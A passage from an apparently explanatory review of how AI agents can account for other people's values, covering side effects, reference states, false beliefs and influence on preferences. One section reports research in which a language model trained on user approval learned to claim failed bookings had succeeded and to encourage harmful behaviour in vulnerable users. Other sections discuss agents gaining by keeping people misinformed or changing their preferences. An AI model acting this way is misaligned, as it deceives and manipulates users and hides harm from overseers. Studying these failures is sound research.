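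This shows that the method can detect a difference in average behaviour and carry it over to another task, once the researchers have specified by hand that onions correspond to money. They did not check whether the human participants would also have differed in the donation task, so the accuracy of the transfer is unknown. The averages are also weak evidence about individuals, because the groups differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviations within them were 0.21 and 0.28. The White group also had a larger share of women, 78% compared with 52%, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest studying the influence of gender separately.

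Sharing also depended on recent experience. In the second round, the computer helped half the participants, and these people shared significantly more in the third round than in the first. The other half's sharing hardly changed. A fixed altruism level, like the one Villin and Dimitrakakis assume, would not account for this effect.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not beliefs or intentions. Participants may have shared because they cared about the other chef, because it kept asking, or because they were paid a flat fee and lost no money by sharing. These motives would lead to different behaviour if helping lost participants money or if nobody asked for help.

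### Evidence that narrows the range

The most direct way to resolve ambiguity like that of the locked room is to observe people in more varied situations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent in a wide enough class of environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. Changing a person's companions, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did, serves a similar purpose. A household robot could use natural variation, such as days when a door is locked or a colleague is away, without arranging experiments.

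Variation alone does not show which choices are mistakes. Shah and colleagues (2019), cited by Hong and colleagues, tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Asking the person helps here. If the robot asks whether they would mind moving from B to C, a single answer can distinguish between all three explanations in the first table.

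However, answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A person with the opposite preferences who always said the opposite of what they meant would give the same answers. The robot therefore has to assume that people usually answer sincerely, though this is easier to check against other evidence than a formula for how people choose. Answers can also vary with the order of the questions, and people are unaware of some of their own biases.

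Feedback after the event avoids some of these problems, because the person reacts to something that has happened instead of imagining it. The distress signal that Bussmann and colleagues proposed would reveal a loss the robot had failed to predict. Feedback is therefore most useful for small and frequent harms, where the robot can learn from a complaint without having done serious damage. The robot has to ask beforehand about harms that are rare and serious.

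## How a wrong estimate of others changes what the agent does

A person's behaviour often fits several accounts of what they want, so an agent will sometimes act on the wrong one. The delivery robot from the first section could make this mistake. On the short route, it loses 4 points and blocks a neighbour's door, so the neighbour loses 10. On the long route, it loses 6 points and bothers nobody. If the robot estimates the neighbour's loss correctly, it takes the long route at any care weight above 0.2.

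### The blocked door, misjudged

If the robot estimates the neighbour's loss at 1, the short route scores −4 − *c*, where *c* is the care weight, and the long route still scores −6. The robot therefore takes the long route only when *c* exceeds 2. At a care weight of 1, it blocks the door, even though that is five times the weight it would need with a correct estimate. The designer could compensate by making the care weight ten times larger, but the robot would then give too much weight to every loss it had estimated correctly.

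Suppose the robot mistakes the loss for a gain of 3, perhaps because it has often seen the neighbour come out to collect parcels from a cart. The short route then scores −4 + 3*c*, which is higher than −6 at every care weight. The difference is 5 points when *c* is 1 and 32 when *c* is 10.

An indifferent robot would have blocked the door too, so in this case the robot's concern has not made the neighbour worse off. Its concern can do harm when it has no other reason to go there. On another day its work takes it elsewhere, and parking at the neighbour's door would require a detour that reduces its own reward by 8. If it believes that the cart gives the neighbour 6, the detour scores −8 + 6*c*, which is positive when *c* exceeds 4/3. The robot then makes the detour and blocks the door, so it loses 8 and the neighbour loses 10.

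| What the robot believes | Care weight 0 | Care weight 1 | Care weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour loses 10 | blocks the door | long route | long route |
| The neighbour loses 1 | blocks the door | blocks the door | long route |
| The neighbour gains 3 | blocks the door | blocks the door | blocks the door |
| The neighbour gains 6, but the door is a detour away | stays away | stays away | makes a detour to block the door |

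The care weight multiplies the whole estimate, including any error in it. A larger weight therefore gives the neighbour more protection if the estimate has the right sign, but makes the robot favour actions that harm the neighbour more strongly if the sign is wrong.

If the reward counts others' losses but not their gains, as in the loss version of the considerate agent, the robot does not take the detour, because the imagined gain of 6 counts as 0. The robot still does not keep the door clear in the third row, because the short route saves it 2. With this reward, an estimate with the wrong sign makes the robot indifferent rather than actively harmful. However, the reward also removes the incentive to do real favours, such as the considerate cook preheating the oven for the next one.

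### Averaging, assuming the worst and asking

The robot can also keep several hypotheses. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to the neighbour losing 10 and 1 − *p* to them gaining 3. The average loss is 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 3, and the robot takes the long route when its care weight exceeds 2/(13*p* − 3).

| Probability of the true hypothesis | Average effect on the neighbour | Care weight needed for the long route |
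|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | gain of 1.7 | none is enough |
| 0.25 | loss of 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | loss of 3.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | loss of 8.7 | 0.23 |

Averaging over the hypotheses corrects the sign of the estimate when the true hypothesis has a probability above 3/13 (about 0.23). Below that, the robot still blocks the door, and caring more about others strengthens its preference for blocking it.

Worst-case scoring counts the loss of 10 however improbable it is, so a care weight above 0.2 is enough to make the robot take the long route in all four rows. This can fail when the designer adds more hypotheses. Suppose that in a new one, the long route runs under the neighbour's bedroom window and the noise gives them a loss of 12. The long route now scores −6 − 12*c*, which is always worse than −4 − 10*c*, so the robot goes back to blocking the door. If abandoning the delivery scores −20 and bothers nobody,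 the robot abandons it at any care weight above 1.6. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar criticism of inverse reward design, a risk-averse method in which the agent avoids unfamiliar states whether they are harmful or beneficial.

Asking the neighbour first can be better than taking either route without asking. With a care weight of 1 and *p* at 0.5, the robot's best choice without asking is the long route, which scores −6. With a reliable answer, it takes the long route half the time and otherwise takes the short one, which scores −4 + 3 = −1. The average is −3.5, an improvement of 2.5 points, so the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting the neighbour is smaller than that. At *p* = 0.9, asking improves the average by only 0.5 points.

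But if the robot is wrongly certain that the neighbour likes the cart, it expects to learn nothing from asking and so has no reason to ask, even though the answer would spare the neighbour a loss of 10. A designer can make some questions compulsory. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent may change some features of its environment freely but must ask its supervisor about others. This works even if the agent is overconfident, but someone has to list the features, and the supervisor may not know what the neighbour wants.

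### Losses on different scales

A robot can rank the neighbour's preferences correctly and still misjudge the size of the loss, because people's choices do not reveal the scale of their rewards. The underestimate in the first example could come from the choice of units alone.

A designer could correct for this through the care weights, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest, for example by rescaling each person's values so that their worst possible outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Suppose two neighbours would each lose 10 from a blocked door. The first neighbour's value function includes nothing worse, while the second's also includes being trapped in a fire, with a loss of 1,000. After rescaling, the first neighbour loses 1 from the blocked door and the second loses 0.01. If the designer then adds the fire to the first neighbour's value function, that neighbour's protection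 against the blocked door also falls to a hundredth of what it was.

Such a rule also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall. Letting people report the size of their own losses would remove that assumption, but it would reward exaggeration. Measuring every loss in minutes would make the numbers comparable, but it would ignore how much more a minute matters to someone running for a train.

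The same difficulty arises when the robot averages over hypotheses about a single person, because each hypothesis has its own scale. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.001 and sets the loss from a blocked door at 100,000, it adds 100 to the average loss and outweighs all the ordinary hypotheses in the table. A cap on losses would prevent this, but it would also make the robot underestimate real disasters.

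### People missing from the model

Anyone the designer leaves out has a care weight of zero, whether or not the designer intended it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys the wider problem of agents whose actions have unexpected consequences because their models ignore parts of their environment.

An agent's concern for the people in its model can make things worse for people outside it. Suppose the long route makes the cart block another door, and the resident there, whom the designer does not know about, loses 30. A robot with a care weight of 0 takes the short route, which gives the neighbour a loss of 10, while a robot with a weight above 0.2 takes the long route and gives the other resident a loss of 30. Empathic DQN could make the same mistake even with people it can see, because the published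 algorithm considers only whoever is closest.

If every hypothesis is about the neighbour, neither averaging nor worst-case scoring would reveal the missing resident, but a complaint could. A designer could let anyone send the distress signal that Bussmann and colleagues proposed, including people the robot doesn't know about. The resident would still suffer the loss at least once before the robot learned anything. They would also have to know which machine was responsible and how to reach it, which babies and cats can't do. A robot that believed every complaint would be too cautious, because one person who dislikes robots could object to every route.

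### Compared with what?

An agent that counts only losses must measure them against a reference state, and a poorly chosen one can make it interfere with people it would otherwise have left alone. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. An ordinary learner ignored the dish, but an agent given a bonus for being able to complete future tasks took it off the belt, because a later task involving the sushi would be impossible once the person had eaten it.

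They define an interference incentive as a case where the extra reward, taken alone, gives the agent a reason to depart from a default policy such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, state A turns irreversibly into state B unless the agent prevents it. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities that a future task will require each state, the agent gains by preventing the change whenever

$$p_A>(1-\gamma)\,p_B$$

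With γ = 0.9, the agent allows the change only if B is at least ten times as likely to be needed as A. The interference stopped when the researchers compared the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When a neural network estimated the values, the same comparison reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per episode.

An agent that considers other people's values can also interfere with them. A value counts only future rewards, so if Ann's lunch is worth 5 to her, her value falls by 5 once she has eaten it. A robot that compares her final value with her initial one would count this as a loss, and could prevent the loss by keeping her lunch from her until the robot has finished working. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem because the others in their experiments act only after the learning agent has finished. Comparing Ann's final value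 with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing also avoids the problem, since she would have eaten her lunch anyway.

The designer must still decide when the imagined inaction begins. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. In a hypothetical case, a robot earns 20 for repairing Ann's lock, a repair worth 10 to her, and its designer penalises any change in her value, up or down.

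| Reference state | Ann's lunch | The vase | Ann's lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | withholds it | closes the door | repairs it, then breaks it again |
| Inaction since the start of the task | leaves it alone | closes the door | repairs it, then breaks it again |
| Inaction since the previous step | leaves it alone | lets the vase break | repairs it and leaves it repaired |

If the comparison restarts at every step, a broken vase becomes the expected outcome once the door is open, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring from the start of the task. But if the robot had done nothing since the start, Ann's lock would still be broken, so the repair counts as a change of 10 for as long as it lasts. The robot does best by collecting its 20 and then undoing the repair. Counting only losses removes this incentive but gives the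 robot no reason to preserve the repair.

Inaction is also a poor default policy for judging harm when doing nothing would be disastrous. A self-driving car that does nothing at full speed will crash, so almost any injury it causes by steering badly looks like an improvement. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to future work.

### Harm through false beliefs

A robot can harm people by changing what they believe, even if it changes nothing they value. McIlraith, Klassen and Alizadeh Alamdari use the term "epistemic side effect" for a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective does not specify. If a robot moves the scissors to another drawer while tidying, their owner will look for them in the wrong place.

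The considerate agent therefore uses the value function *V*(*h*, *s*) instead of *V*(*s*), where *h* is the history of what the person has observed. The history determines what the person will do next, and the true state *s* determines what happens to them when they do it.

One test of the method takes place in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then a person comes in who did not see what the robot did. The table shows the person's extra loss when the robot considers only its own task, when it assumes the person can see everything, and when it models what the person can see.

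| Situation | Own task only | Assumes the person sees everything | Models what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cupboard with expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The wet floor is the clearest case of a wrong estimate. The robot in the middle column knows that the person loses 10 by slipping and gives this loss plenty of weight, but it still knocks over the sign because it wrongly assumes the person can see that the floor is wet. In the expired food case, the person is harmed by acting on a true belief. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the person learns that there is food inside, cannot tell that it has expired, eats it, and gets sick.

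The robot in the last column also did well when its model of the person was wrong. It expected them to check both cupboards, but it had taken four extra steps to put everything back where they would look first. The researchers set the care weight to 4.01, which suggests that the choice may have been close. Suppose moving everything into the dish cupboard would have taken the robot only two extra steps. The person would then lose half a step on average, and the robot would have preferred this to putting everything back at any care weight below 4.

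The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. In an earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggest that a robot could generate these policies itself by sampling possible reward functions and simulating how a person with each one would act. To do this, the robot would have to know what the person can observe, which the robot in the middle column got wrong.

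The method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward, so the robot may benefit from keeping someone misinformed. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, set during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that a shopping mall is closed. He might catch the disease if he went, so a robot using this reward would do better to leave him with his false belief. If the robot has overestimated the danger, Bob stays at home unnecessarily and never learns that he had reason to complain.

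### Fewer complaints without less harm

If a designer trains an agent to avoid complaints, it may learn to prevent people from noticing harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

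In another task, users asked for help with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were inclined to reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A designer who looked only at average ratings would see satisfied users and could miss the harm.

Williams and colleagues mixed safety training into the process and used other language models to filter out problematic conversations. Both measures had limited success, and the filter sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose tasks in which they expected trouble, and no real users took part, so the experiments show that manipulation can happen but not how often it would.

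A designer can weaken the incentive by treating complaints as evidence about people's values and basing the agent's reward on those values, counting even losses that people have not noticed. But an agent that plans far enough ahead could still gain by influencing the evidence.

### Changing what others want

The neighbour's preferences have stayed fixed in all these examples, but the robot could also change them. A neighbour who finds the door blocked every morning may lose interest in going out. The robot would then be right to estimate that the blocked door matters little to them.

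Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using an extended Markov decision process. A person has a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the designer has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate the result.

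In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He gives the first showing a reward of −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later showing a reward of 100. The total reward is positive from the third showing on. The next table covers five of the eight objectives they compared.

| Who judges each step | What the best policy does if Bob starts out disliking the theories |
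|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | converts him even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he was at the start | leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at that moment, with any influence on him forbidden | leaves him alone |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | leaves him alone |

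The considerate agent's fixed list of value functions resembles the third row. An agent that kept updating its estimate of the neighbour and judged each step by the latest one would resemble the first row.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences works here only because he starts out disliking the theories. If he began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. This approach can also make someone miserable. In an example the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though that life is worth −10 per step by his new preferences.

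Carroll and colleagues point out that the right judge may not be identifiable from the mathematics alone. Converting Bob can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related problem for systems that learn from people's moral judgements. A later judgement may deserve more weight if the person has thought about the case more carefully, but a designer might want to ignore other changes. Telling them apart requires knowing why the person's judgement changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one person to whole populations.

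### When some hypothesis always objects

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the last row of the table. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here *EU*_θ is the expected total reward under θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the agent chooses one that no change would make better for one θ without making it worse for another. The rule compares two outcomes separately for each version of the person, by that version's own standards, so it needs no common scale.

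A designer could apply the same test to hypotheses about the neighbour. The hypothesis that they lose 10 from a blocked door would rule out the short route, and the hypothesis about noise would rule out the long one, so the robot would never set off. Worst-case scoring let it deliver at low care weights, but under this rule the care weight makes no difference. A loss of 0.01 under one hypothesis rules out a policy that is worth 100 under all the others. Adding hypotheses makes the robot less likely to overlook an objection, but it can only reduce the number of permitted policies.

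Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing will often be the only policy that qualifies, as in Bob's case. They suggest that designers should then reconsider whether to build the system. This suggestion is reasonable for a system that recommends videos, but less so for a robot that brings someone their medicine.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more permissive rule for influence on preferences. The designer sets limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total over a period, relative to a baseline policy. The baseline could be inaction or, for a teaching system, the influence of a human tutor.

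These limits allow the system to act, but the designer has to choose their size and find a way to measure preferences. A limit on distance restricts welcome changes, such as a pupil's growing enthusiasm for mathematics, as tightly as unwelcome ones. Measuring change over short periods can also miss gradual shifts. If the robot's neighbour gradually stopped using the front door over two years, the change in any one month might never exceed the limit.
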